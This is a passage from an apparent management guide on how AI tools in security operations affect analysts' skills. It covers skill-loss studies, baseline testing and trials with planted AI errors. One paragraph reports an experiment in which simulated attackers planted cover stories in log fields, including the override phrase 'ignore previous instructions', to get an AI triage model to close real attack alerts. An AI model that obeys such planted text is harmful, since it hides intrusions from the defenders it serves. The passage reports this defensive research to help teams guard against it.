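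The main limit of the Trio study is that participants took the quiz straight after the task, so the study cannot show what they knew a month later or whether the AI group would have caught up with more use. Shen and Tamkin also told people to work as fast as they could and paid everyone the same, so participants had little reason to learn. Those conditions resemble a SOC with a queue of alerts more than a classroom.

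Telling staff not to use AI may not be enough when testing their skills without it. In the researchers' first pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about a quarter still did. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform where they could record screens.

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested recall after a delay. They gave first-year students three exercises in C, with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search, and analysed the results of 55. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the exercises and the search group 69%. On questions about the work straight afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. The ChatGPT group forgot no faster but had taken in less to begin with, as we would expect if using AI had kept them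 from forming skills. However, some of the questions asked about details of the students' own code, which a person can forget without being a worse programmer.

Not every experiment finds harm. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier experiment in which AI improved Python beginners' coding and made no significant difference to what they retained, either immediately or a week later.

The only evidence on effects over years is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed a stronger sign of AI-style work improved more slowly, except for those on the team lists of two elite competitions. The researchers favour the explanation that these competitions select people who were already using AI to learn and turn away those who were using it to avoid practice. An alternative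 explanation is that people keep learning if they know they will have to perform without AI.

### When the AI disappears partway through

Some experiments remove the AI without warning, as in an outage. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions. They removed the assistant after 12 problems. On the last three problems, people who had used it solved 57%, against 74% for people who had worked unaided throughout, and skipped almost twice as many problems.

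In the first experiment, the researchers removed people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that filter by copying answers. They fixed this in a second experiment, which used an unaided test at the start and kept 585 people. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and this is the better estimate. The difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

People don't forget fractions in 15 minutes, so this isn't skill atrophy either. Some participants seem to have stopped trying. Others may have lacked the warm-up the unaided group got from solving 11 similar problems by hand. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst afterwards, scoring 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people who never had AI. As with Trio, people chose how to use the assistant. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026)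 found much the same with logic puzzles. People who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and they asked more often when help was easy to get.

So a single surprise test without AI can mislead a SOC. An analyst who struggles for the first half hour may have lost the skill, or may just be annoyed and out of rhythm. A second and third attempt would help show which. If the work soon returns to its old standard, the analyst was rusty or unsettled, but if it doesn't, the analyst probably needs training.

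### What security teams report

No comparable experiment has measured SOC analysts' skills before and after AI, and the evidence in security is mostly opinion. The best-known recent figures come from a survey by Swimlane, which sells AI and automation for security operations. It covered 500 security staff and leaders at American and British organisations that already use AI. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 24% of respondents said AI had limited their ability to build skills.

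That question concerns building skills, so the answers are evidence about missed skill formation but provide little evidence about atrophy. They are also self-assessments. People can sometimes judge their own learning, and the AI group in the Trio study did report learning less, but they reported this after getting much of a quiz wrong. An analyst who always works with AI gets no such quiz, so the true share could be well above or below a quarter.

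Job satisfaction is not a reliable indicator of whether AI use is eroding analysts' skills. *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 91% of those who said AI had held their skills back also said it had made their work more satisfying, compared with 92% of those who said it had helped them learn. A manager therefore can't judge from high satisfaction scores in the yearly staff survey whether analysts could manage an outage.

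In the same survey, 92% of respondents were confident that they could spot an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. Their confidence is weaker evidence of that skill than a test, such as the phishing trial that measured how often people catch an AI's errors. About half said they would trust their own judgement when the AI's answer conflicted with the evidence or could disrupt the business, which is sensible, but an analyst has to notice the conflict first. The respondents' greatest worry about using more AI was that analysts would rely on it too heavily, which suggests that they are either less sure of themselves than they say or worried about their colleagues.

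Three-quarters of leaders described AI as extensively deployed, compared with about half of practitioners. The two groups worked at different organisations, so this doesn't prove that managers misread their own teams, but it is a reason to ask the analysts directly.

Gartner, a research and advisory company, forecasts that 75% of SOC teams will lose foundational skills by 2030. This is a prediction, though people sometimes quote it as a finding. The 75% refers to teams, and the forecast doesn't specify how much skill a team must lose to be counted. Nobody will be able to check it in 2030 unless somebody records now what SOC teams can do without AI.

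### The dispute over entry-level work

Practitioners disagree most about how AI will affect juniors. In *Is AI dulling skills — or creating smarter cybersecurity professionals?*, Livingston (2026) asked experts whether newcomers will still build the instincts the job needs or develop new kinds of expertise with AI.

People who worry about skill loss say that dull work, such as the receptionist alerts, was how juniors learned. Muncaster quotes Cody Cornell, Swimlane's chief executive, who wants employers to rethink training and career paths now that AI does more of that work. In Swimlane's survey, 47% of respondents expected the profession to become harder to enter. Most of them expected employers to ask more of new recruits, and the rest expected juniors to have fewer chances to gain experience.

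Others expect the junior job to change rather than disappear. SecureWorld's *The SOC Is Changing Fast* describes analysts who were once valued for how fast they could sort alerts and are now valued for how well they interpret and challenge the AI's output. In the Swimlane survey, 41% expected new specialist roles in overseeing and validating AI. The old work didn't always teach analysts well either. In a 2025 report by the security company Abnormal AI, which Muncaster also cites, 73% of analysts said that manual or reactive tasks were stalling their careers. The figures on both sides come largely from companies that sell AI products.

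The disagreement is about whether people can learn to check an analysis without having done many themselves. The Trio result is discouraging because the widest gap was in finding errors, which is most of what a supervisor of AI has to do. A hopeful reply is that a junior could study 50 finished AI investigations in the time it takes to do five by hand. That might work if the junior had to reach a verdict before seeing the AI's. Bergh and Vassar note that people generally remember better what they have had to produce or recall themselves, so reading 50 correct verdicts and agreeing with each one would probably teach very little.

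Both sides could be right, depending on how many alerts an analyst has already handled. An analyst probably learned a good deal from the first hundred receptionist alerts and nothing from the thousandth. Nobody seems to have measured when the benefit ends. Until someone does, giving all such alerts to the AI risks harming juniors' training, and giving them all to juniors wastes a good deal of their time.

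A company could also leave the matter to its staff. In the interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), some junior software developers deliberately kept practicing without AI. Whether developers did this depended on the person, not on length of experience, so a manager can't assume that everyone does it.

An employer who accepts all this may still choose not to train juniors, because training costs money now and the trained analyst may leave for a competitor. Each company would rather hire experienced analysts trained elsewhere, but if they all do that, there will eventually be too few to hire.

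### How far the findings carry over to a SOC

The colonoscopy studies may in some ways understate the risk to security analysts' skills. A doctor using AI still carries out the whole examination and looks at every image. A SOC tool may investigate and close an alert before any person sees it, so the analyst gets far less practice than the Polish doctors did. Analysts may also rely on AI for years, whereas the Trio task took half an hour and the Polish comparison covered a few months.

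The tools have also changed since Shen and Tamkin tested a chat assistant, which ran on a model that is now old. They expect larger skill losses with AI agents, because someone using an agent doesn't even have to think about what to ask.

However, a programmer who makes a mistake usually finds out within seconds, when the program fails, which is probably how the people without AI learned so much. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert may not find out for months, if ever. Where nobody reviews closed alerts, analysts learn less from handling alerts by hand than programmers learn from programming by hand, so they lose less when AI does the work.

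Neither field requires much of what a SOC analyst needs to know. Spotting a polyp mainly takes close looking, while an investigation involves piecing together events from several systems and knowing, for instance, that the accountant always works late at the end of the month.

AI use probably causes missed skill formation in security, as it does in other fields. Several randomised experiments, in more than one subject, found that people who let AI do a task learn less from it, and there is no obvious reason why security should be exempt. But the size of the effect can't be applied to security, so these experiments don't justify telling a board that AI will make new analysts 17 points worse. For atrophy among experienced staff, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A team that can address only one of the two harms should start with people who are learning something new.

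### Judging the risk in one team

A manager can get a rough idea of the risk by asking when each person last did a task from start to finish without AI, and whether they ever have. The dental software company has two analysts and a contractor:

| Person and task | Record without AI | Likely problem | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior analyst, ten years' experience, investigating a break-in on the old servers | Many cases, the last one two years ago | Possible atrophy | A few practice cases |
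| The same analyst, on the cloud system the company adopted last year | None | Missed skill formation | Teaching, then practice |
| Analyst hired last year, any investigation | None | Missed skill formation | Teaching, with supervised cases |
| Contractor, any investigation | Works by hand for another client every week | Probably neither | Check that this is true |

The senior analyst appears twice because one person can be out of practice in one skill and never have learned another. The analyst never learned how the cloud system's logs work, so a practice case on that system would mostly be frustrating. A beginner's course on the old servers would waste the analyst's time. Job title and years of service would not have shown that the analyst needs different training for each system.

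These entries are guesses about where to look for lost skill. The senior analyst may be as good as ever on the old servers, as the experienced Norwegian doctors were at finding polyps. The new analyst may have been practising at home.

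## Choosing which skills to keep and measuring them

The dental software company now has a rough list of skills that its analysts may have lost or never learned. It shouldn't start training yet, because some of those skills may not be worth having. If AI does a task better than people do, practising it by hand may waste the analysts' time.

### The argument for letting skills go

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an Amazon Web Services agent on 794 simulated incidents in cloud systems, and the agent recognised 97.1% of the real attacks. Using records from security operations centres, the paper estimates that second-tier analysts, who take the cases that first-line staff escalate, recognise roughly 85 to 90%. The agent and the analysts worked on different cases, and Amazon was testing its own product, but a lead of that size is plausible. The agent had no such lead in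 dismissing harmless alerts (73.4%, against 70 to 80% for analysts), so a team has to compare them task by task.

Adding a person to a good tool doesn't always help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments from 420 papers. People working with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair did about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. An analyst who overrules a good tool on a hunch makes the result worse, and practice at the task may only make the analyst more willing to overrule the tool.

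These experiments measured performance while the AI was working, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that they don't establish what happens to skills in the long run. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, offer a model that covers the other days. Suppose the AI gets a share *α* of tasks right when it works, a worker alone gets a share *s* right, and the AI fails with probability *π*. If the company leaves everything to the AI whenever it works, the expected share of tasks done right is

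(1 − *π*)*α* + *πs*.

Raising the worker's skill by one point therefore adds *π* points, whatever the value of *α*. If the AI is unavailable 2% of the time, training an analyst from 50% to 70% adds 0.4 percentage points. If it is unavailable 10% of the time, the same training adds two points. A better AI changes neither figure. So whether people should keep a skill depends on how often they will need it, even if AI beats them at the task. Singh and colleagues conclude that a company whose workers can't leave for a rival should train them only to the level at which they can take over.

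A gain of 0.4 points would rarely justify the training, so under the model so far, letting the skill lapse is usually the better choice. But the model gives every task equal weight and assumes that failures happen at random. In security, one mishandled intrusion can do more harm than a thousand misjudged emails, and an attacker may choose when it happens.

The model also leaves out any AI errors that a weaker worker would catch, so while the AI is working, that worker's involvement can only make the result worse. This is too pessimistic if people and AI miss different attacks. An analyst who misses 12 attacks in 100 would then still catch most of the three that the AI misses. The pooled experiments suggest that the difficulty is knowing when to overrule the AI.

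### What can go

Command syntax is the easiest thing to give up, and the exact layout of a report and the first draft of a routine script can go too. An analyst who has forgotten how to phrase a log search can look it up, as long as the reference is stored outside the AI tool, but one who doesn't know that the login server keeps logs won't think of searching them. Dolan (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, describes a review which suggests that handing mental work to AI can erode particular learned skills, while basic abilities are probably more resilient. If that is right, an analyst who forgets a command loses little and can relearn it.

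Practitioners disagree about how much testers need to remember. In *AI Can Find Bugs, But Human Knowledge Still Proves Them*, Sims argues that finding the hardest flaws means connecting small details, which testers can do only if they remember them. Sims recommends that testers keep practising code review, debugging, exploit writing and the manipulation of web requests by hand. Sims teaches a course in exploit writing, which is a reason to give the argument somewhat less weight, but the point about connections seems right. It supports remembering how systems fail more than it supports memorizing commands.

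A skill that a senior analyst can drop may still be worth teaching to a junior. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) draws a comparison with calculators, which did not stop schools from teaching arithmetic. In Security Point Break's *Balancing AI Efficiency and Human Judgment in Cybersecurity*, Dean De Beer, co-founder of a security company, makes a similar point about a SOC's dull first-line work, though he doesn't want to preserve busywork for its own sake.

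### What airline pilots kept and lost

Aviation has the best-known study of which skills survive automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had averaged nearly 18,000 hours in the air, most of them in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and graded three things:

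- **Flying by hand.** Pilots followed a programmed route with the autopilot on, then steering by hand with computer guidance, then with neither.
- **Navigation.** They flew an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing using radio beacons, without the computer that normally tracks the route.
- **Recognising faults.** The researchers made instruments give false readings, having secretly disabled the system that warns of such faults.

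Hand flying held up fairly well, even though only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with all the aids off. Flying the arrival without aids, they strayed off course once in 48 assignments and missed an assigned altitude five times. But during the abandoned landing, pilots steering by hand with computer guidance missed their assigned speed 12 times in 32.

Navigation went much worse, and only one of the 16 pilots avoided a significant error. Fifteen could still tune the beacon receiver, so they hadn't forgotten how to work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science. Seven pilots missed the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading.

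Noticing a fault and acting on it turned out to be separate skills. When the altimeter began to lag, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but five didn't look at another altimeter. All five drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who looked.

The study is only indirect evidence that skills fade, because nobody tested these pilots before they got used to automation. Navigating by beacon may simply be harder than holding a course. The pilots had also practised the two skills unequally, since eleven sometimes flew with the autopilot off and none practised with beacons. However, Casner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that supports their conclusion, in which pilots trained, stopped flying for four months, and lost far more of their thinking skills than their hand skills.

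SOC work involves few hand skills, though running a familiar search is close to one. Keeping track of an intrusion, including which accounts the intruder has used and which expected logs are missing, is much more like navigation. A manager who watches an analyst quickly run a search without AI has tested the equivalent of tuning the receiver, not the ability to keep track of an intrusion.

### Choosing the skills to keep

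The team can go through its tasks one at a time and answer three questions about each.

1. **What happens if the AI is unavailable, wrong or manipulated?** These need separate answers, because an outage may only cause delay while a wrong verdict lets an intruder stay.
2. **How quickly must a person act?**
3. **Could another tool or supplier fill in within that time?** A second AI product helps in an outage. It helps less against manipulation, since both products may run on the same model, and text planted in a log reaches both.

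If serious harm would occur before a substitute for the AI was available, someone on the staff should be able to do the whole task unaided. If a substitute would be available in time, the staff need only enough skill to check the result. If neither delay nor error would matter much, the staff don't need to maintain the skill. These rules are common sense and have not been tested, and two sensible managers could disagree about which one applies to a task.

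The dental software company's answers might look like this:

| Task | If the AI is unavailable | If it is wrong or manipulated | Time to act | Who else could do it | Skill to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing phishing reports | Reports pile up | A stolen password goes unnoticed | Hours | Mail filters, another AI tool | Judging a doubtful email |
| Confirming a reported flaw | The report waits | Engineers chase nothing, or ignore a real hole | Days | The outside testing firm | Reproducing ordinary flaws in the company's own product |
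| Reconstructing an intrusion from logs | Nobody knows what the intruder reached | The intruder stays in | Hours | An incident-response firm, slowly | The whole investigation, at a basic level |
| Deciding to shut down a system | The decision takes longer | Clinics lose their bookings for nothing, or a theft continues | Minutes | Nobody outside | The whole decision |
| Restoring from backup | The restore is slower | An infected copy goes back into use | Hours | The backup supplier, in part | The whole restore, from written instructions |

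**Phishing reports** are emails that staff have forwarded as suspicious. The company can stop maintaining the skill of sorting hundreds a day by hand, especially since AI help made analysts faster and more accurate in a Microsoft trial (Bono, 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*). But attackers write these emails and can include text meant for the AI, so someone still has to be able to read one and tell where its link really goes.

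**Confirming a flaw** means proving that an attacker could use it on the system as installed. Sims separates a lead, which is worth investigating, from a finding, which someone has tested. The tester should be able to name what the attacker controls, which boundary the attack crosses and the exact steps that reproduce it. Confirming the patient-list flaw takes a test login and a changed number in a web address. The company should keep this skill, but it can send flaws that require weeks of study to the testing firm.

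**Reconstructing an intrusion** is the strongest example of a skill worth keeping even though AI looks good at it. Amazon's agent recognised nearly all the attacks, but found only 41.9% of the further evidence that engineers expected from a thorough investigation. This doesn't prove that a person would find more, but it does show that a correct verdict can leave out more than half of that evidence. A company that evicts an intruder from one account needs to know about any others the intruder controls. An outside firm would also lack local knowledge. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of about fourteen months inside a university's SOC, found that even first-line triage drew on knowledge of the organisation's own systems, users and recurring alerts.

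**Shutting down a system** depends least on technical analysis. CyberScoop's *Why judgment is emerging as cybersecurity's defining skill*, by Dimitrios Bougioukas of the training company Hack The Box, describes an account that was suddenly very active at three in the morning. The recommendation was to disable it. An experienced analyst saw that the same thing happened every quarter when the company closed its books, and that disabling the account would have stopped payments midway. Bougioukas suggests judging separately whether an action can be undone and how much it would disrupt. For example, disconnecting the server that handles everyone's logins is easy to undo but can still stop a whole company for a morning.

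**Restoring from backup** mostly means following instructions, so nobody needs to memorise the commands. Choosing a copy that predates the intrusion is the hard part, because someone must first reconstruct how the intrusion unfolded. The instructions should exist on paper, since an attack that destroys the servers may also make the AI and the shared drive unavailable.

Government advice for industrial plants is similar. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, written by CISA in the US, ASD's ACSC in Australia and several partners, warns that staff may lose manual skills. It advises operators to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, to plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and to check its output against other sensors. A SOC might check the AI's output against the original log.

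### Why asking people isn't enough

People who use AI are poor judges of their own work, so asking analysts whether they still have these skills is easy but unreliable. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from a law-school admission test. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that the participants scored about three points above a comparison group's norm but overestimated their own scores by about four points.

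Experts also misjudge how AI affects their work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers working on projects they knew well forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. With AI, their tasks took 19% longer. Those tools are now old, and AI probably does speed such people up today, but the programmers were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

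These studies concern performance with AI. There is little reason to expect analysts to judge their performance without it more accurately, since they rarely get to observe it. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' self-ratings predicted neither how they handled an AI's answers nor how well they did. Likewise, the 92% of respondents in Swimlane's survey who were confident they could spot a bad AI recommendation may not be able to.

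Job satisfaction is an even worse measure of skill, because it can rise for the same reason that learning falls. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that AI tutors get high ratings for instant answers and smooth conversation, which spare students the effort they would learn from. Similarly, an analyst may reasonably enjoy a job that AI has made easier.

### A baseline test

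A baseline test measures what people can do now and gives later tests a point of comparison. *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out that skill loss shows when people do worse on an assessment they once passed.

1. **Choose the cases.** Take 20 closed cases whose answers the team knows, half of them real attacks, and change the names and dates so that nobody recognises them. Have a second person check the answers.
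2. **Don't let analysts pick.** METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI, let programmers submit their own tasks and then decided at random which ones they could do with AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One finished none of the no-AI tasks. A fixed set avoids the first problem, and a supervised session helps with the second.
3. **Split them fairly.** Pair cases of similar difficulty and put one of each pair into set A and the other into set B. One analyst does A with AI and B without, and the next does the reverse. Draw the order at random, so that tiredness doesn't always fall on the no-AI cases.
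4. **Really switch the AI off.** Many participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies used it after being told not to.
5. **Run the AI alone on all 20.** This costs almost nothing, and shows whether the analysts improve on the tool or make it worse.

Accuracy needs two figures, one for attacks missed and one for harmless cases escalated, because an analyst who escalated every case would score perfectly on the first alone. Speed is the time taken to reach a verdict, and fast wrong answers should earn no credit.

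The quality of reasoning is harder to score. Begimher and colleagues listed in advance the facts that an investigation should uncover beyond those in the alert, and gave no credit for rewording the alert. A SOC can do the same and ask analysts for the log entry behind each fact. The scorer shouldn't know which cases involved AI. Two scorers will still disagree sometimes. Amazon's engineers agreed on 94.2% of verdicts, but their lists of new findings overlapped by only 81.3%.

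Suppose the dental company's two analysts get these results:

| Analyst | Correct with AI | Correct without AI | Expected facts found without AI | Typical time with AI | Typical time without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 70% | 9 min | 22 min |
| Hired last year | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 30% | 8 min | 41 min |

With AI, nobody could tell the two apart. Averaging their unaided scores would give 6.5 out of 10, which doesn't reflect either one's skill and would make a mild refresher seem right for both. For the same reason, a larger SOC should report juniors' and seniors' scores separately.

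If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap as large as the drop from nine to five about one time in seven. The missing facts and the 41 minutes strengthen the evidence that AI made a difference, but a second set of cases would strengthen it more.

Good tools help people, so there would be a gap between the two columns even if nobody had lost any skill. To detect atrophy, the company should compare unaided scores from one test to the next. To decide whether to train someone now, it should compare their unaided score with what the task demands. For example, the task might require an analyst to establish within four hours how an intruder got in and which accounts they used. If the senior analyst can do that, 22 minutes a case is good enough.

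The test also provides little evidence of whether analysts would catch the AI's mistakes. If a tool gets three cases in 100 wrong, about three in four analysts would encounter no AI errors in their ten AI-assisted cases.

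## Testing whether people catch the AI's mistakes

A good AI tool makes so few mistakes that a team could wait months to see whether its analysts catch them, and it would never learn about the ones everybody missed. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, the study inside a university's SOC, analysts and the AI flatly disagreed on seven tickets. Each time, the AI's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as harmless. No analyst overturned a "harmless" verdict, but the tickets would look the same whether the AI never dismissed a real attack or did so and nobody noticed.

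In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), SOC staff were more concerned about over-reliance than about invented facts. They feared that a model they trusted would dismiss a real attack and nobody would notice. Planting false verdicts makes it possible to measure that risk, because whoever plants them knows the right answers.

### Microsoft's trial

Bono's randomised trial of Microsoft's phishing agent used planted errors on professional security analysts. The 167 analysts, all from outside Microsoft, each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

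- **Control (52 analysts).** They saw the emails in random order and had no AI.
- **With AI (56 analysts).** They saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read a short explanation. The emails that the agent had flagged as malicious came first.
- **Sorted only (59 analysts).** They got the emails in the agent's order, but nobody told them that an AI had sorted them.

The agent had judged all 93 emails in the pool correctly, so Bono had to invent its mistakes. To make a false "harmless" verdict, Bono took a malicious email, changed the verdict, and attached the explanation from a similar email that really was harmless. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation written for a genuine one. Each analyst's 25 emails included one malicious email with a false "harmless" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. Bono told the analysts with AI that about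 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "harmless" ones were right, which was true of the emails they saw. The analysts' pay depended on speed and accuracy.

The control group judged the same kinds of email without any verdict, so its mistakes show how hard the emails were.

| Email and AI verdict | Analysts with AI who got it wrong | Control analysts who got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
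| Malicious, AI right | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, AI right | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious, AI wrongly said harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, AI wrongly said malicious | 54% | 48% |

When the AI correctly labelled an email harmless, it prevented many false alarms. When it wrongly labelled a malicious email harmless, analysts missed the attack almost three times as often. False "malicious" verdicts made little difference, because about half the analysts thought those emails were malicious even without a verdict. Bono concludes that analysts did not accept "malicious" verdicts uncritically, but with about 50 people in each group, the trial may have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

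The analysts with AI seem to have become less willing to call an email malicious, but only slightly worse at telling good from bad. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, measures the ability to tell threats from harmless items separately, as *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Among emails that the AI labelled harmless, the control group caught 83% of the malicious ones and raised false alarms on 35% of the harmless ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.3. The analysts with AI caught 54% and raised false alarms on 14%, which gives about 1.2. Their greater reluctance to flag these emails made some sense, since they knew that only one "harmless" verdict in 20 was wrong.

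Bono calculated that if the agent closed every email it labelled harmless and analysts reviewed only the rest, they would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails in the queue, they would still find 3.1 times as many. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from shortening the queue and the other 17% from the AI's verdicts and explanations.

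Microsoft sells the agent, and the trial was small for testing whether people catch its mistakes. Each analyst saw one false "harmless" verdict, so 46% is about 26 people and 17% is about nine. The true gap could plausibly be between 12 and 46 percentage points. The task took under an hour, and the analysts were new to the agent and did not know the company. After months of correct verdicts, they might check less, or they might learn where the agent is weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so the 46% may not apply to a different job.

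The order of the emails may also explain part of the gap. Analysts with AI saw the flagged emails first and then 20 that the AI had labelled harmless, including the one attack it had missed. A long run of harmless emails might dull anyone's attention. A comparison with the sorted-only group could show how much of the gap came from the order, but Bono compares mistakes only between the analysts with AI and the control group.

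### Whether anyone should review "harmless" verdicts

Bono concludes that analysts should not review emails that the agent calls harmless, because they mostly agree with the agent and the reading takes time. The product already works this way.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 reported emails, of which 120 are malicious. The AI flags 96 of those and misses 24. It also flags 24 harmless emails, so it labels 880 emails harmless in all. The trial's results give a rough idea of what would happen under different arrangements. (The paper labels its times per email as seconds, but they only add up as minutes.)

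| Arrangement | Found among the 96 the AI flagged | Found among the 24 it missed | Total found | Analysts' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts review everything without AI | 79 | 20 | 99 | 39 |
| Analysts review everything and see every verdict | 84 | 13 | 97 | 32 |
| AI closes what it labels harmless | 84 | 0 | 84 | 6 |
| Analysts see verdicts on flagged emails and judge the rest independently | 84 | 20 | 104 | 41 |

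Letting the AI close emails saves 26 hours compared with showing analysts every verdict, but lets 13 more attacks through, so analysts would spend two hours reading for each additional attack caught. For ordinary junk aimed at staff with little access, Bono may well be right that the time is better spent elsewhere, but the two hours are worth spending at a company whose accountant can pay suppliers from a mailbox. Independent review finds the most attacks, but analysts would also raise about 300 false alarms on emails the AI correctly labelled harmless, compared with about 120 when they can see the verdicts.

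Closing emails automatically becomes easier to justify as the AI improves. If the AI missed only three attacks, people would catch one or two of them in the same 26 hours. But the company has to know that the AI misses three attacks and not 24, and it can't find out unless someone opens closed emails.

Analysts would also lose practice with ordinary emails, as they would with the receptionist alerts, because they would see only the 120 flagged emails. An attacker who found wording that the AI doesn't flag could keep using it.

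Phishing may also be a favourable case. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested AI triage in a simulated company network modelled on what Google has published about its own. Fifty-nine of the alerts showed part of an attack. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small and cheap model, closed 31 of them, and Gemini 4 closed 21. Several alerts can belong to one attack, so closing one doesn't always hide the attack, but the small model closed every alert for 17 of the 39 detected attacks, and Gemini 4 did so for 12. Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, so a manager who looked only at the length of the queue would have seen a large improvement.

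Canale also let a simulated attacker write text into fields that an intruder would control, such as a program's file path. Direct orders to the model, such as "ignore previous instructions", rarely worked, but cover stories did, such as a claim that the site's engineers had authorised the program for an urgent repair. Of the attacks that the small model had not already closed by itself, the attacker got 22% closed on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. The attacker saw the verdict after each attempt, which a real intruder might not.

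The results were much better when a fixed rule limited what the model could close. Canale's recommended system sends the most serious alerts straight to analysts and lets the model close others only when it reports high confidence. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached analysts whatever the model's output. Gemini 4 erased none of the other 25, but it erased four of 23 on fresh simulated data. The two results are closer than they look, because a model that erases one attack in eight on average could still erase none of 25 by chance. The network and the attacks were artificial, but a rule that sends the most serious alerts straight to analysts is easy to copy.

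How the AI investigates also affects how many attacks it misses. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) set up GPT-4.1, now an old model, in five common ways and gave each version the same 1,247 alerts. All five dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts. A redesigned system, which had one agent challenge the proposed verdict and required stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on, dismissed 3%. Asking the AI to review its own work within the same conversation was no substitute. One version that did so corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

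Error rates vary too much for a company to rely on one from somebody else's study, but it can estimate its own by reviewing a sample of what its AI has closed. In the example, a tenth of the closed emails is 88, which would take about three and a half hours to review. Analysts should reach their own verdict before they see the AI's, which reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. The sampled emails also have to be mixed with flagged ones so that analysts can't tell what the AI decided.

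The sample would contain only about two of the 24 missed attacks, so it is mainly useful for estimating the error rate, and it is rather small even for that. If analysts check *n* closed emails and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. With a clean sample of 100, the rate could therefore still be 3%, or 26 missed attacks in 880 emails, which is slightly more than in the example. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes a clean sample of about 300 emails.

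This arithmetic is right only if the reviewers catch every attack in the sample. If they catch only half and find two, the sample probably held about four. The company can plant errors to estimate what share its reviewers catch, then correct for the attacks they miss.

### Why people miss rare threats

After the AI sorts the emails, fewer than three in 100 of those left are malicious, and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people a simulated office job with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell faster and faster as attacks became rarer. They call this the "prevalence paradox", in which the more attacks an automatic filter removes, the more likely a person is to miss those that remain. They also considered whether an attacker could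 cause this effect deliberately.

Laboratory studies of visual search, in which people look for an object in a cluttered picture, help to explain the effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how people become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare. They decide sooner that nothing is there, and they look at fewer of the objects in each picture. Much of the effect of rarity is a higher threshold for reporting a target, like the one the AI's "harmless" verdicts seem to have caused in Bono's trial. An analyst who checks closed alerts may be influenced by both the rarity of real threats and the AI's verdicts.

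Obvious remedies for missing rare targets do little. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several that researchers tried in one set of experiments, including making people work more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right, but this also produced more false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, add that the benefit of a burst fades within a few dozen pictures, and that if one searcher misses a rare target, a second tends to miss it too. A SOC that has two tired analysts approve the same closure may therefore gain less safety than it expects.

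### False threats in airport scanners

Airports have used planted tests the longest. Bombs almost never turn up in hand luggage, so many airports use *threat image projection*, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The Department for Transport's page on *threat image projection library software* lists the set of fictional threats it has approved for UK scanners.

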